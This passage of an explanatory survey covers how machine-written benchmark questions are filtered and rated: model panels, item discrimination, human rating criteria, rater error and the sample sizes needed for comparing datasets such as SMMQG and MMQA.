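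People then edited the machine-written questions to make them sound natural, without seeing the answers or pages. An edit that changed a question's meaning could therefore have left it mismatched with the answer that the round trip had confirmed.

### Testing items on a panel of models

A larger group of answering models gives more information about each question. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used such a panel in *BenchBench* to compare how well models write tests. They summarised the topics and vocabulary of four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Six models (eight for computer science in English) wrote new questions from these summaries, and ten to twelve models answered them.

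The team dropped items that broke the required format or could not be scored. It also used a judge model to find items that were ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly answered. The judge saw the question, the reference answer and a few of the panel's answers. Of 16,669 items, 14,893 remained, so 10.7% were defective by these criteria. The writers had no source documents, so the rate could be quite different for a pipeline like SMMQG.

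The surviving items also have to separate strong models from weak ones. Item discrimination measures this as the correlation, across the panel, between getting one item right and scoring well on the rest of the test. Here is an invented example with four models.

| Model | Score on the other items | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | right | right | wrong |
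| 2 | 80% | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | 60% | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | 50% | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Discrimination | | 0.95 | 0.32 | undefined | −0.95 |

Item A separates the two better models from the two worse ones, while item B does so only loosely. All four models get item C right, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Item D is suspicious because the better models get it wrong. One common cause is a wrong reference answer, so correct answers are marked wrong.

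Zheng and colleagues report these figures for the six models that wrote questions in every subject. The discrimination figures include only surviving items that software could score without a judge.

| Question-writing model | Broken items | Mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
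| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

The averages range from 0.19 to 0.30, so a typical item is more like B than A. The questions were probably too easy to produce a better result. On the English computer science items, the panel answered 85% to 91% correctly on average, depending on the writer.

Writers that produced more broken items tended to write questions with lower discrimination, with a correlation of about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their questions are faulty. That is plausible, but with only six models, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance nearly one time in five. It also depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which is best on both measures. Among the other five, the correlation is only about −0.15. The ranking of the writers also changes with the subject. Qwen3-Next is last in the table but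 had the highest discrimination of the six on computer science questions in Chinese.

Skill at answering questions correlated only weakly with skill at writing them (rank correlation of about 0.37), so a team can't safely assume that the top model on a leaderboard will write the best test. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote data-analysis tasks in three scientific fields. GPT-5.6 Sol was generally better at solving tasks, but Opus wrote harder ones. Ten models averaged 66.2% on Opus's tasks and 75.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol's.

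In their pipeline, the model that writes a task also tries to solve it several times, and revises it if it succeeds too easily, for up to ten rounds. This seems to have reversed the usual bias in favour of the writer. On tasks written by Opus, Opus scored 62.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.5%. On tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus scored 82.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.9%. The round trip favours a model by keeping questions it can answer, whereas this filter works against the writer by keeping tasks it often gets wrong.

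Filters also change how hard a test is. The writers in *BenchBench* labelled their questions from level 1, simple recall, to level 5, long chains of reasoning. By the published counts, the filter removed 4% of the level 1 questions and 20% of the level 5 questions. Hard questions are more difficult to write correctly, so many of these removals were probably justified. Some of the removed questions may have been sound, but too hard for the judge model to follow.

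A human audit was too small to show whether the automatic checks and human raters find the same problems. Two people looked at 150 items and both fully rated 146, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five. The flaws were somewhat more common among writers with many broken items, but there were only five across six writers. Doubao had the second-highest share of broken items, but the raters found no fatal flaw in the 22 of its items that they checked.

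### How far to trust a model's approval

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares model and human decisions on the same items. The benchmark has 1,613 questions about simulated workplaces, where colleagues share figures, slides and messages and later correct them. Models checked whether the cited records were enough to reach the reference answer, and looked for ambiguous questions, wrong answers and questions that gave the answer away. The team then gave a mix of 50 accepted and 50 rejected items to three people who didn't know the models' decisions.

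| Model's decision | Items | No person rejected it | At least one person rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Rejected | 50 | 21 | 29 |

This is good evidence for the filter. An objection from any of the three reviewers counted as a rejection, and they objected to none of the accepted items. They did object to 29 of the others, so they weren't just approving everything. However, 50 items is a small sample. If people would reject 6% of all accepted items, a sample of 50 would still contain no such item about one time in twenty. At that rate, the full benchmark would have nearly 100 faulty questions.

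The models were also too strict, since people found nothing wrong with 21 of the 50 items the models rejected. A pipeline can easily replace lost items, so the losses matter little if they are random. They matter more if the models tend to reject unusual or difficult questions, because the test then loses the items that would have distinguished the best systems from one another.

The result applies to one set of prompts and one kind of document. The *YourBench* raters found about 15% of questions faulty after filtering, but that filter only matched quotes and removed duplicates. A model that checks each question against its evidence would probably filter much better than string matching, though nobody ran both on the same questions.

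Other teams have also used models for the final quality ratings, without human ratings for comparison. In *SPM-Bench*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write 2,703 questions about microscope images from published physics papers. Four models from different companies then rated 200 of the questions from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5 gave the lowest average rating, 3.86, and Qwen 3.6 Max gave the highest, 4.71. The researchers report an overall average of 4.08, although the mean of the four averages in their table is 4.29. They take the ratings as strong evidence of near-expert quality.

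The raters disagreed by almost a full point about the same questions, and the study gives no way to tell which was more accurate. GPT-5.5, the strictest rater, also had the lowest score on the test itself by the team's main measure. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it had become too cautious in specialised fields. GPT-5.5 may also have been right on some questions where the reference answer was wrong, which would explain both its low score and the low ratings it gave. A microscopist could check this by reviewing the questions where its answers differ from the reference answers.

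In *AutoSciBench*, the two models that wrote the tasks also rated them, along with the human-made benchmarks that the project started from. Both models gave the generated tasks higher average scores than the human-made ones in all three fields. In computational biology, for example, the human-made tasks averaged 3.18 out of 5, Opus's tasks 3.93 and GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks 4.28.

Part of this gap comes from the rating criteria. One of the three was how much a task demands planning, tool use and multiple steps, which is close to what the pipeline was revising its tasks to demand. The human-made materials science tasks scored 1.39 on that criterion but 4.76 on whether the question has one clear, checkable answer, where the generated tasks scored only 3.49 and 3.93. Kim and colleagues gave the raters each question and its data files but not the reference answer, so even a perfect score would not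 show that the reference answer was right.

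## What human raters check in a generated question

A model's approval of a test question is hard to interpret until people have judged questions of the same kind. Wu and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 300 Wikipedia questions from SMMQG, 60 in each style, mixed with 120 questions from MMQA. The crowdworkers saw each question with its reference answer, the requested style and the sources, and gave it five ratings.

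### The five ratings

Raters score fluency from 1 to 5. They answer yes or no on the other four: style faithfulness, source relevance, answerability and answer correctness. An invented example shows what each rating can catch. Suppose the pipeline has two sources about a made-up island:

- a passage that reads "Harrow Point Lighthouse stands on the north coast of Ellery Island. Ruth Calder designed it."
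- a table called "Lighthouses of Ellery Island", which lists Harrow Point (first lit in 1884, 31 metres tall), Gull Rock (1902, 24 metres) and Sand Bay (1911, 18 metres)

The user wants a multi-hop question that needs both. A good one is "How tall is the lighthouse that Ruth Calder designed?", with the answer "31 metres". Each row below is a version of this item with a different flaw.

| Rating | Faulty item | Likely fault in the pipeline |
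|---|---|---|
| Fluency | "What is the height that the lighthouse which Ruth Calder designed is having?" | The model joined two simple questions clumsily |
| Style faithfulness | "Who designed Harrow Point Lighthouse, and how tall is it?" | The model wrote a compound question instead of a multi-hop one |
| Source relevance | "How tall is the oldest lighthouse on Ellery Island?" | The model listed the passage as a source but used only the table |
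| Answerability | "How many steps does the lighthouse that Ruth Calder designed have?" | The model relied on its memory or made something up |
| Answer correctness | The good question, with the answer "24 metres" | The model read the wrong row |

Wu and colleagues gave the raters mostly lenient definitions. A fluent question is grammatical, well phrased and concise, but the description of a score of 5 mentions only grammar and phrasing, so a wordy question can earn full marks. A question counts as answerable if the sources allow at least a superficial answer, and an answer counts as correct if it is reasonable. Raters had to ignore their own knowledge, so an answer that repeats an outdated or false statement from a source still counts as correct. This rule suits a test of how well a system uses documents.

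The definition of source relevance is stricter. Raters answer "no" for a source that is on the right topic but contributes nothing useful. This matters for testing retrievers, because a retriever that finds only the table for the "oldest lighthouse" question has found everything needed to answer it but gets credit for just one of the two listed sources.

GPT-4-Turbo had already checked each item's answer and style, so the raters' checks of these measured the errors it had missed. The published verification prompts don't cover fluency or source relevance, so the raters were probably the first to check the finished items for those.

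### Faults that can pass all five

A question can pass the source relevance check without needing all its sources, because Wu and colleagues told raters to answer "yes" when two sources contain the same useful information. If the lighthouse passage also gave the tower's height, for example, the question about Ruth Calder's lighthouse would need only the passage but would still pass. The finished test would include it as a cross-modal question about a text and a table, even though a system that can't read tables could get it right. The share of questions with relevant sources is therefore only an upper limit on the share that need all their sources.

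Raters can also miss ambiguity. "Which lighthouse on Ellery Island is under 30 metres tall?" has two right answers, but raters may accept the question because its reference answer, "Gull Rock", is reasonable. The published question about the attendance at a Colts matchup that took place twice has a similar flaw.

The raters did not assess a question's difficulty, triviality or realism, or whether a model could answer it from memory. "What kind of building is Harrow Point Lighthouse?" is a fluent extraction question with a relevant source and a correct answer, even though the question contains the answer. "What is the combined height of the lighthouses on Ellery Island?" also meets the criteria if the requested style is numerical, though people seem unlikely to ask it.

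Ratings of single items can't reveal faults in the whole set, such as fifty questions about the same paragraph. K, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *AURA-QG*, had people compare sets instead. For each of 24 passages, five to seven annotators chose the better of two sets of questions. The researchers also scored each set automatically on four measures. People preferred the set that covered more of the passage in 19 of the 24 cases. They preferred the set with more answerable questions in 17 cases and the one with less repetition in only 12, as expected by chance. The annotators' instructions named all four qualities, so the result shows which automatic measures match people's choices but is weaker evidence of what people would value unprompted.

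### How SMMQG and MMQA scored

In the pooled results, SMMQG scored higher than MMQA on every rating. Its fluency averaged 4.53, compared with 3.68 for MMQA. Raters judged all the sources relevant for 93.0% of SMMQG items and 85.8% of MMQA items, the question answerable for 94.7% and 85.8%, and the answer correct for 92.7% and 80.0%. Style faithfulness was nearly equal, at 98.3% and 96.7%, and the gap in source relevance is small enough that it could be due to chance.

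These averages mix different kinds of question, because the SMMQG sample covers five styles and the MMQA sample only two. MMQA's single-modality questions resemble SMMQG's extraction questions. Its "compose" questions, which replace a name in one question with a second question, resemble SMMQG's multi-hop questions. Each row in this table covers 60 items.

| Kind of question | Fluency | Style faithful | Sources relevant | Answerable | Answer correct |
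|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMMQG extraction | 4.73 | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| MMQA single-modality | 3.77 | 100% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| SMMQG multi-hop | 4.47 | 98.3% | 91.7% | 100% | 95.0% |
| MMQA compose | 3.57 | 93.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| SMMQG compare and contrast | 4.52 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| SMMQG numerical | 4.50 | 100% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| SMMQG compound | 4.43 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

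SMMQG's lead over MMQA widens when the comparison is limited to the two matched styles. On these, 95.0% of SMMQG's answers are correct, 15 points above MMQA, and 98.3% of its questions are answerable. Its other three styles lower its average, with 91.1% of their answers correct. Comparison questions are the weakest, and raters found 7 of their 60 answers wrong. The study has no MMQA questions in these three styles, so the ratings can't show whether crowdworkers would have done better on them.

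The low MMQA scores are probably partly due to the bonus that Talmor's team paid crowdworkers for moving far from the template wording. If a rewording changed the meaning, the question would no longer have matched its answer. Starting from stilted template questions would also explain some of the fluency gap.

Raters judged 22 of the 300 SMMQG reference answers wrong and 16 of the questions unanswerable. The two groups probably overlap, because a rater can't confirm an answer that the sources don't support. If they overlap completely, only 6 of the answerable questions had a wrong answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the study on questions from a biology textbook, all five ratings were slightly lower.

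### What wrong reference answers do to scores

An error rate of 7.3% (22 in 300) in the reference answers matters a great deal for strong models. If a grader follows the reference answers strictly and a model's mistakes never match a wrong reference answer, a model that is right on a share *a* of the questions scores *a* × (1 − 0.073).

| Questions the model gets right | Score it receives | Share of its lost marks that are the test's fault |
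|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.6% | 10% |
| 90% | 83.4% | 40% |
| 97% | 89.9% | 70% |
| 99% | 91.7% | 88% |

The models' ranking doesn't change, and the gaps between them shrink only slightly. But most of the 99% model's apparent mistakes are errors in the test, so they don't show where the model needs work.

The ranking of models can change if some of them make the same mistakes as the question-writing model. A model that gets only 93% of the correctly marked items right but repeats the wrong reference answer on half of the faulty ones would score 89.8%, level with the 97% model in the table. The question-writing model itself and models closely related to it are the most likely to gain in this way.

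Wrong reference answers do less damage if the judge disregards them, as SMMQG's judge was allowed to do. Scores on MMQA suggest that it disregarded many of them. On a separate sample of the same two kinds of MMQA question, GPT-4-Turbo scored 96.4 and Claude 3 Opus 93.0. If 20% of the reference answers were wrong, as the raters thought, a strict judge that gave half marks on each of those items could have awarded at most 90.

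Either the judge often overruled the reference answers, or the raters marked many correct answers as wrong, which is possible because only one person rated each item. Comparing the judge's grades with the raters' verdicts item by item would show which happened. If the judge did overrule the reference answers, the scores depend less on the quality of the test and more on how well GPT-4-Turbo interprets the sources. The judge offers less protection against wrong reference answers on SMMQG's own items, because the model that wrote a wrong answer may well grade it as correct.

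GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judge that saw only the reference answers, gave GPT-4-Turbo 87.8 on SMMQG instead of 93.4, and Claude 3 Opus 82.7 instead of 86.5. Strict grading would lower the top scores like this if some reference answers were wrong. However, the judge also raised the weakest system's score from 45.3 to 56.9, so it must have been more generous in other ways.

Tests written by people also contain defective questions. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave three Korean models 7,340 questions from Korean examinations and teaching materials, then had GPT-5.4 classify the 5,808 wrong responses by cause. It attributed 342 of them (5.9%) mainly to a defective question, such as one with a wrong official answer or two identical options. Defective questions, missing material and unreadable outputs together made up 11.2% of all errors, and 21.9% of errors on the group of questions where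 the models did best, with 88.5% of responses correct.

### Judging the question before seeing the evidence

A rater who has just read the source may not notice that a question is unclear. For example, "How tall is the lighthouse that she designed?" makes sense to someone looking at a passage about Ruth Calder, but a user who sees only the question can't tell who "she" is. SMMQG's form put the sources next to the question, so its raters may have missed such cases when judging fluency.

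Kim, Kang and colleagues had professional annotators rate their generated questions in two stages. Their pipeline starts from an existing exam question and lists the knowledge needed to answer it. GPT-5.5 then writes a new multiple-choice question that needs the same knowledge but makes it harder to apply. In the first stage, annotators see the new question, its options and the correct answer, and judge only how it reads. They must record these judgments before they see the list of knowledge, which they use in the second stage to judge the content. They rate each item as pass, borderline or fail on each criterion. A borderline rating counts as a failure, and any rating below a pass requires a written reason.

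| Stage | What annotators check | Items that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Without the knowledge | The question reads naturally in Korean and its meaning is clear | 7.0% |
| 1. Without the knowledge | The case is realistic and doesn't read like a list of conditions assembled for the answer | 3.3% |
| 1. Without the knowledge | The length, grammar or format of the options doesn't give the answer away | 5.0% |
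| 2. With the knowledge | The listed knowledge and the facts of the case are enough to support the answer | 2.0% |
| 2. With the knowledge | The question demands the intended kind of application | 4.3% |

Annotators found a fault in 49 of the 301 items (16.3%). All 301 had passed eleven checks by GPT-5.5, and GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, had answered them all wrongly. The fault rate looks much worse than MMEnterprise-Bench's, where people rejected none of 50 items that models had accepted. Some of the difference must come from the stricter rule used for the 301 items, under which one borderline mark is enough to fail an item. The most common complaint was poor readability, which a check on evidence and answers doesn't cover.

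Even with two stages, some judgments depend on the evidence. Annotators saw the correct answer from the start, which can make a vague question look clear. In the first stage, they were not supposed to verify the answer with their own expertise. That check was left to GPT-5.5 and to the second stage, where annotators judged the answer against a list of knowledge that GPT-5.5 had drawn up.

KLEAR's automatic checks suggest how much SMMQG's five ratings could miss. Among 1,964 first drafts, GPT-5.5 flagged a wrong answer in 1.2%, more than one correct option in 1.9% and an unclear question in 1.1%. Far more drafts failed to test what they were supposed to. In 33.5%, a reader could reach the answer by a shortcut, and 27.5% stated the knowledge the reader was meant to supply. GPT-5 nano answered 61% of the drafts correctly from the question and options alone, so the pipeline treated them as too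 easy. These figures reflect one model's judgment of multiple-choice questions, and a free-text question has no options to eliminate. Still, a set of questions could score about as well as SMMQG's on answerability and correctness even if many of them could be answered by a shortcut.

### The same names for different checks

Researchers rated machine-written questions long before SMMQG, using lists of criteria that overlap but seldom match. *Evaluation methodologies in Automatic Question Generation 2013-2018*, by Amidei, Piwek and Willis, surveyed 37 papers and found that evaluation methods varied too much for readers to compare the systems reliably. Evaluations of other machine-written text have the same problem. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a review of 165 papers whose human evaluations used 204 dimensions of quality, which the reviewers reduced to 71 distinct criteria.

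Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to establish a common list of rating dimensions in *QGEval*. They examined the errors in a trial batch of questions, consulted two education experts and chose seven dimensions, each rated from 1 to 3. Three postgraduate students then rated 3,000 questions about 200 passages. The table compares the *QGEval* list with SMMQG's, KLEAR's and the list two people used to audit the *BenchBench* items.

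| What the rater checks | Wu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Kim, Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and phrasing | Fluency | Fluency, conciseness | Not rated | Readability |
| A single clear meaning | Not rated | Clarity | Ambiguity | Readability, in part |
| Enough information to answer | Answerability | Answerability | Solvability | Knowledge sufficiency |
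| A correct reference answer | Answer correctness | Answer consistency | Key correctness | Knowledge sufficiency, in part |
| No contradiction of the source | Not rated | Consistency | Not rated | Not rated |
| Every listed source is useful | Source relevance | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| The requested kind of question | Style faithfulness | Not rated | Format compliance | Target-level structure |
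| A realistic case | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Natural construction |

Only SMMQG asked human raters to check source relevance, because the other three projects didn't attach several sources to each question. None of the four asked raters how hard a question was.

Even where two rows match, a low score can mean the question is wrong in one study and the answer is wrong in another. Fu and colleagues gave each model a passage and an answer and asked for a question to fit, so a low score for answer consistency means the question is wrong. In SMMQG, the model writes both the question and the answer, and raters treat the answer as wrong.

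Of the criteria, answerability has the widest range of meanings. An SMMQG rater given the lighthouse passage would call the question "Where does Harrow Point Lighthouse stand?" answerable. In *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (2024), raters see a highlighted answer in the text and give full marks only if it is exactly what the question asks for. With "Ruth Calder" highlighted, the same question would score zero. *A Question Type Driven and Copy Loss Enhanced Framework* (2020) requires the information in one source sentence to answer the question, so a multi-hop question that needs two sources would score poorly.

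Other definitions depend less on the answer. Raters for *QRelScore* (2022) judged answerability by whether the question contained the right names, content words and question type. K and colleagues used software instead of raters. It searches the document for the passage that best matches the question and labels the question answerable if the match scores above 2.5. *QAScore* (2022), which uses "answerability" for a human rating, warns readers not to confuse it with an automatic measure of the same name. Comparing a figure like SMMQG's 94.7% with an answerability score from another paper therefore requires comparing the definitions too.

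Relevance also means different things in SMMQG and QGEval. In SMMQG the sources must help with the question, while in QGEval the question must fit the passage and ask for key information. QGEval's criterion should penalise trivial questions, but the average score was 2.99 out of 3, so raters rarely deducted points.

Combining ratings can hide which quality a question lacks. The raters in *AnswerQuest* (2021) scored fluency and answerability together on one scale from 1 to 4, so a clumsy question with a clear answer could get the same score as a fluent one without a clear answer. Among the 15 sets of questions that Fu and colleagues compared, the set GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote without examples had the highest fluency (2.995 out of 3) but the lowest answer consistency (2.157). Answer consistency was also the only one of the seven dimensions they rated on which the best five sets differed significantly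 from the worst five. SMMQG's most visible lead over MMQA was in fluency, but fluency barely separates good questions from bad ones when competent models write them.

Raters also apply some checks more consistently than others. Krippendorff's alpha measures this consistency, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In QGEval's first round, alpha was 0.56 for answer consistency, 0.35 for answerability and 0.23 for fluency. After the raters reviewed and discussed suspicious scores, alpha rose to 0.80, 0.66 and 0.43. In the *BenchBench* audit, Zheng and colleagues used scales from 1 to 5 for ambiguity, key correctness, solvability and format compliance. Alpha was 0.02 for key correctness and negative for the other three. They attribute this partly to the two raters using the scales differently and to scores bunched near the top.

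The two raters agreed more often on the audit's yes-or-no label for a fatal flaw, giving the same answer on 97.3% of 146 items. Most of that agreement was on items that neither of them flagged. They agreed on only one of the five items that at least one of them flagged.

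## How many questions and how many raters a study needs

SMMQG's good ratings come from 25 people who each judged a small share of the items. How much to trust these ratings depends on how many items people rated and how often they made mistakes.

### Twenty-five workers, one rating per item

Wu and colleagues recruited crowdworkers through Prolific, an online platform for paid research studies. Workers had to live in the US, the UK, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand or Canada, speak English as their primary language and hold at least a bachelor's degree. Each earned £17 for a task of up to 90 minutes, or £11.33 an hour. The instructions, with three worked examples, took about 15 minutes, which left 3 to 4 minutes per item.

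Each worker filled in an online form with 20 items and three attention checks. Three of the 20 were test items for which the researchers already had the right ratings, and a worker who got all three right earned another £8. The other 17 came from a shuffled pool of 300 SMMQG items and 120 MMQA items. Twenty-four workers rated 17 pool items each and one rated 12, which adds up to 420, so each item got only one rating. Shuffling was sensible because an unusually strict or lenient worker then affected both datasets. Including bonuses, the study cost £489 before platform fees, or about £1.16 per item.

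Eight workers got all three test items right, 13 got two, and four got one or none. Together they got 50 to 54 of 75 right, or about 70%. The test items varied in difficulty, so some may have been harder than usual. The paper doesn't state how many of an item's five ratings had to be right for the item to count. If all five did, a worker who gets 93% of individual ratings right would pass about 70% of test items, since 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70.

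Raters who wrongly rejected 7% of correct answers would reject about 21 out of 300. SMMQG's raters rejected 22, so rater error alone could explain nearly all of their rejections. The 7% rate is probably too high, because the ordinary items may have been easier than the test items. The raters also weren't rejecting answers at random, since they marked 20% of MMQA's answers wrong. But nobody rated the 22 answers a second time, so we don't know how many were really wrong.

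The researchers reviewed the responses of the four weakest workers and corrected them, without knowing which dataset each item came from. The review covered at most 68 of the 420 items. They don't report how many ratings they changed.

Three test items are too few to identify weak workers. If all 25 workers were equally good, each with a 70% chance of getting any test item right, then on average about nine would get all three right, 11 would get two and five would get one or none. The actual split of 8, 13 and 4 is close to that, so the four lowest scorers may just have been unlucky. A weaker worker could also go unnoticed, since someone who gets only 60% of test items right has a 65% chance of getting at least two of the three right and so avoiding review.

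### What 300 items can show

Even with perfect raters, a sample gives only an estimate. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of samples. For a share p of n items, the interval extends about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

on either side. For the 278 correct answers out of 300, that is 2.9 percentage points. The formula breaks down near 100%, where it gives a margin of zero for a perfect sample, so the table uses a more reliable version, the Wilson interval.

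| Items | Answers rated correct | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMMQG, all five styles | 278 of 300 | 92.7% | 89% to 95% |
| MMQA, both kinds of question | 96 of 120 | 80.0% | 72% to 86% |
| SMMQG multi-hop | 57 of 60 | 95.0% | 86% to 98% |
| SMMQG compare and contrast | 53 of 60 | 88.3% | 78% to 94% |

The intervals for SMMQG and MMQA don't overlap, so the difference in answer correctness is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of items. But only four items separate the two SMMQG styles, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three. The sample is therefore too small to show that comparison questions are the weakest style.

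The biology textbook study by Wu and colleagues has the same problem. They sampled 150 questions, and raters marked 91.2% of the answers correct. The 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 95%, so the drop from 92.7% could easily be chance. Neither 91.2% nor the 86.4% reported for source relevance is a whole number of items out of 150, so some ratings may be missing.

These intervals describe what the pipeline would produce if someone ran it again. For a user who cares only about the existing 1,024 Wikipedia items, the margin of error falls from 2.9 points to about 2.5, because raters saw 29% of those items.

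### Choosing the number of items in advance

To compare two sets of questions, researchers should decide what difference matters and work out how many items would reveal it. The chance of detecting a real difference of a given size is the study's power, and 80% is a common target. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each set needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

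items, where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of good items in the two sets. For 80% and 90%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is 196. The last column assumes £1 per rating, roughly SMMQG's rate before bonuses, and one rater per item.

| True shares of good items | Items needed in each set | Cost of rating both sets |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 95% | about 70 | £140 |
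| 80% and 90% | about 200 | £400 |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 | £860 |
| 95% and 97% | about 1,500 | £3,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the required sample, though percentages near 100% need a slightly smaller one. As question-writing models improve, most of the differences worth measuring will be in the bottom rows, where a study the size of SMMQG would usually miss them.

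SMMQG compared 300 of its own items with 120 from MMQA, which gave it about a 70% chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 80%. Splitting the same 420 ratings evenly between the two datasets would have raised the chance to about 83%. The split was uneven because SMMQG also covered three styles that MMQA lacks.

The study found large differences, and the evidence for them is stronger than the paper's statistics suggest. Wu and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a gap at least as large would appear by chance if the two datasets were equally good. Repeating the test on the pooled counts, calculated from the published percentages, gives smaller p-values than they reported.

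| Rating | SMMQG | MMQA | Printed p-value | Recomputed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style faithfulness | 295 of 300 | 116 of 120 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Source relevance | 279 of 300 | 103 of 120 | 0.07 | 0.025 |
| Answerability | 284 of 300 | 103 of 120 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Answer correctness | 278 of 300 | 96 of 120 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

The change matters most for source relevance, where SMMQG's lead could be due to chance by the printed p-value but is significant at the usual threshold by the recomputed one. The same test reproduces two p-values that the team printed for single styles, 0.006 for the sources of extraction questions and 0.025 for answer correctness, so the mistake seems to affect only the pooled comparison. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

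### Sixteen good items out of sixteen

Finding no faults in a small sample is weak evidence that a test is sound, though researchers sometimes rely on it. If a share e of all items is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all good is (1 − e)ⁿ. A pipeline that gets 10% of its items wrong would therefore pass a check of 16 items about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

The table gives the highest fault rate that would still produce a spotless sample one time in twenty.

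| Items checked, none faulty | Fault rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If raters find no errors in a sample, dividing 3 by the number of items gives a rough 95% upper bound on the error rate. A perfect sample of 16 rules out a very bad pipeline, but it can't confidently distinguish SMMQG's quality from MMQA's. All 16 answers would be right about 3% of the time at MMQA's measured error rate of 20%, and about 30% of the time at SMMQG's 7.3%.

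### One rater or three

Adding items reduces sampling error but not the effect of raters' mistakes. Suppose that 95% of a set's items are good, and that each rater independently misjudges 10% of the good items and 10% of the faulty ones. The measured quality then depends heavily on how many people rate each item and on the rule for combining their ratings.

| Rule | Good items rejected | Faulty items accepted | Share of all items accepted |
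|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 10% | 10% | 86.0% |
| Two raters, either can reject | 19% | 1% | 77.0% |
| Two raters, both must reject | 1% | 19% | 95.0% |
| Three raters, majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% | 92.5% |
| Three raters, any can reject | 27.1% | 0.1% | 69.3% |

With one rater, a set that is 95% good appears 86% good, and rating more items would only make researchers more certain of the wrong figure. Using three raters and a majority vote removes most of the bias. Using two raters and rejecting an item only if both reject it gives exactly 95% here, but only because the number of good items wrongly rejected happens to equal the number of faulty items wrongly accepted. This rule still accepts about a fifth of the faulty items.

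The right rule for combining raters' judgments depends on the purpose. When cleaning a test before publication, it makes sense to let any rater reject an item, because losing a good item does little harm, while a faulty item that is accepted stays in the test. Lee and colleagues applied that rule to MMEnterprise-Bench. Three reviewers who each had a 10% error rate would have objected to 13 or 14 of the 50 accepted items. The actual reviewers objected to none, so they seldom rejected good items. A majority vote is better for estimating a test's error rate.

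One rater per item is easier to defend when a study compares two datasets. Rater mistakes shrink the measured gap between the datasets. If the true shares are 95% and 80%, single raters who misjudge 10% of items would report 86% and 74%, a gap of 12 points instead of 15. Detecting that gap takes about 170 items per set, compared with about 70 if raters made no mistakes. With a majority vote of three raters, about 94 items would be enough, but each needs three ratings, so the total is about 280 ratings per set instead of 170.

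For a fixed budget, Wu and colleagues were probably right to spread their ratings over many items when asking whether SMMQG beat MMQA. SMMQG's true lead may even be larger than the one they measured. Their design gives weaker support for the claim that 92.7% of SMMQG's answers are right, and they could not use it to calculate how often two raters would agree. A compromise that needs few extra ratings is to have several people rate a random subset, use it to estimate the raters' error rate, and adjust the figures for the rest.

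All of this assumes that raters' mistakes are independent, but a lenient rater tends to be lenient on every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that when researchers compare systems using human ratings, accounting for each rater's habits across items produces higher p-values, meaning weaker evidence that the systems differ. The best number of raters per item also rose, from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings.

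People disagree about safety and toxicity for good reasons, so those numbers are far too high for factual checks, such as whether a table gives the height of a lighthouse. But the same analysis found that variance increases when separate groups of raters handle separate batches of items, and SMMQG is an extreme case, with 25 batches and one rater for each. The p-values above, including the recomputed ones, treat all 420 ratings as independent, so they are somewhat too small. Shuffling the pool reduces this problem for the comparison with MMQA, but not for the averages.

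### How many raters a five-point scale needs

A majority vote doesn't suit a five-point rating such as fluency. Researchers usually average the scores, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be. If r is the correlation between two people's scores for the same items, the reliability of the average of k people's scores is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, uses this formula to choose the number of raters. In an existing collection of human-rated drawings, two people's creativity scores correlated at 0.39, but the average of eight people's scores had a reliability of 0.84. The researchers wanted a reliability of at least 0.75, which takes five raters at that correlation. They planned to estimate the correlation for each type of rating in a pilot of 30 drawings before setting the number of raters for the rest.

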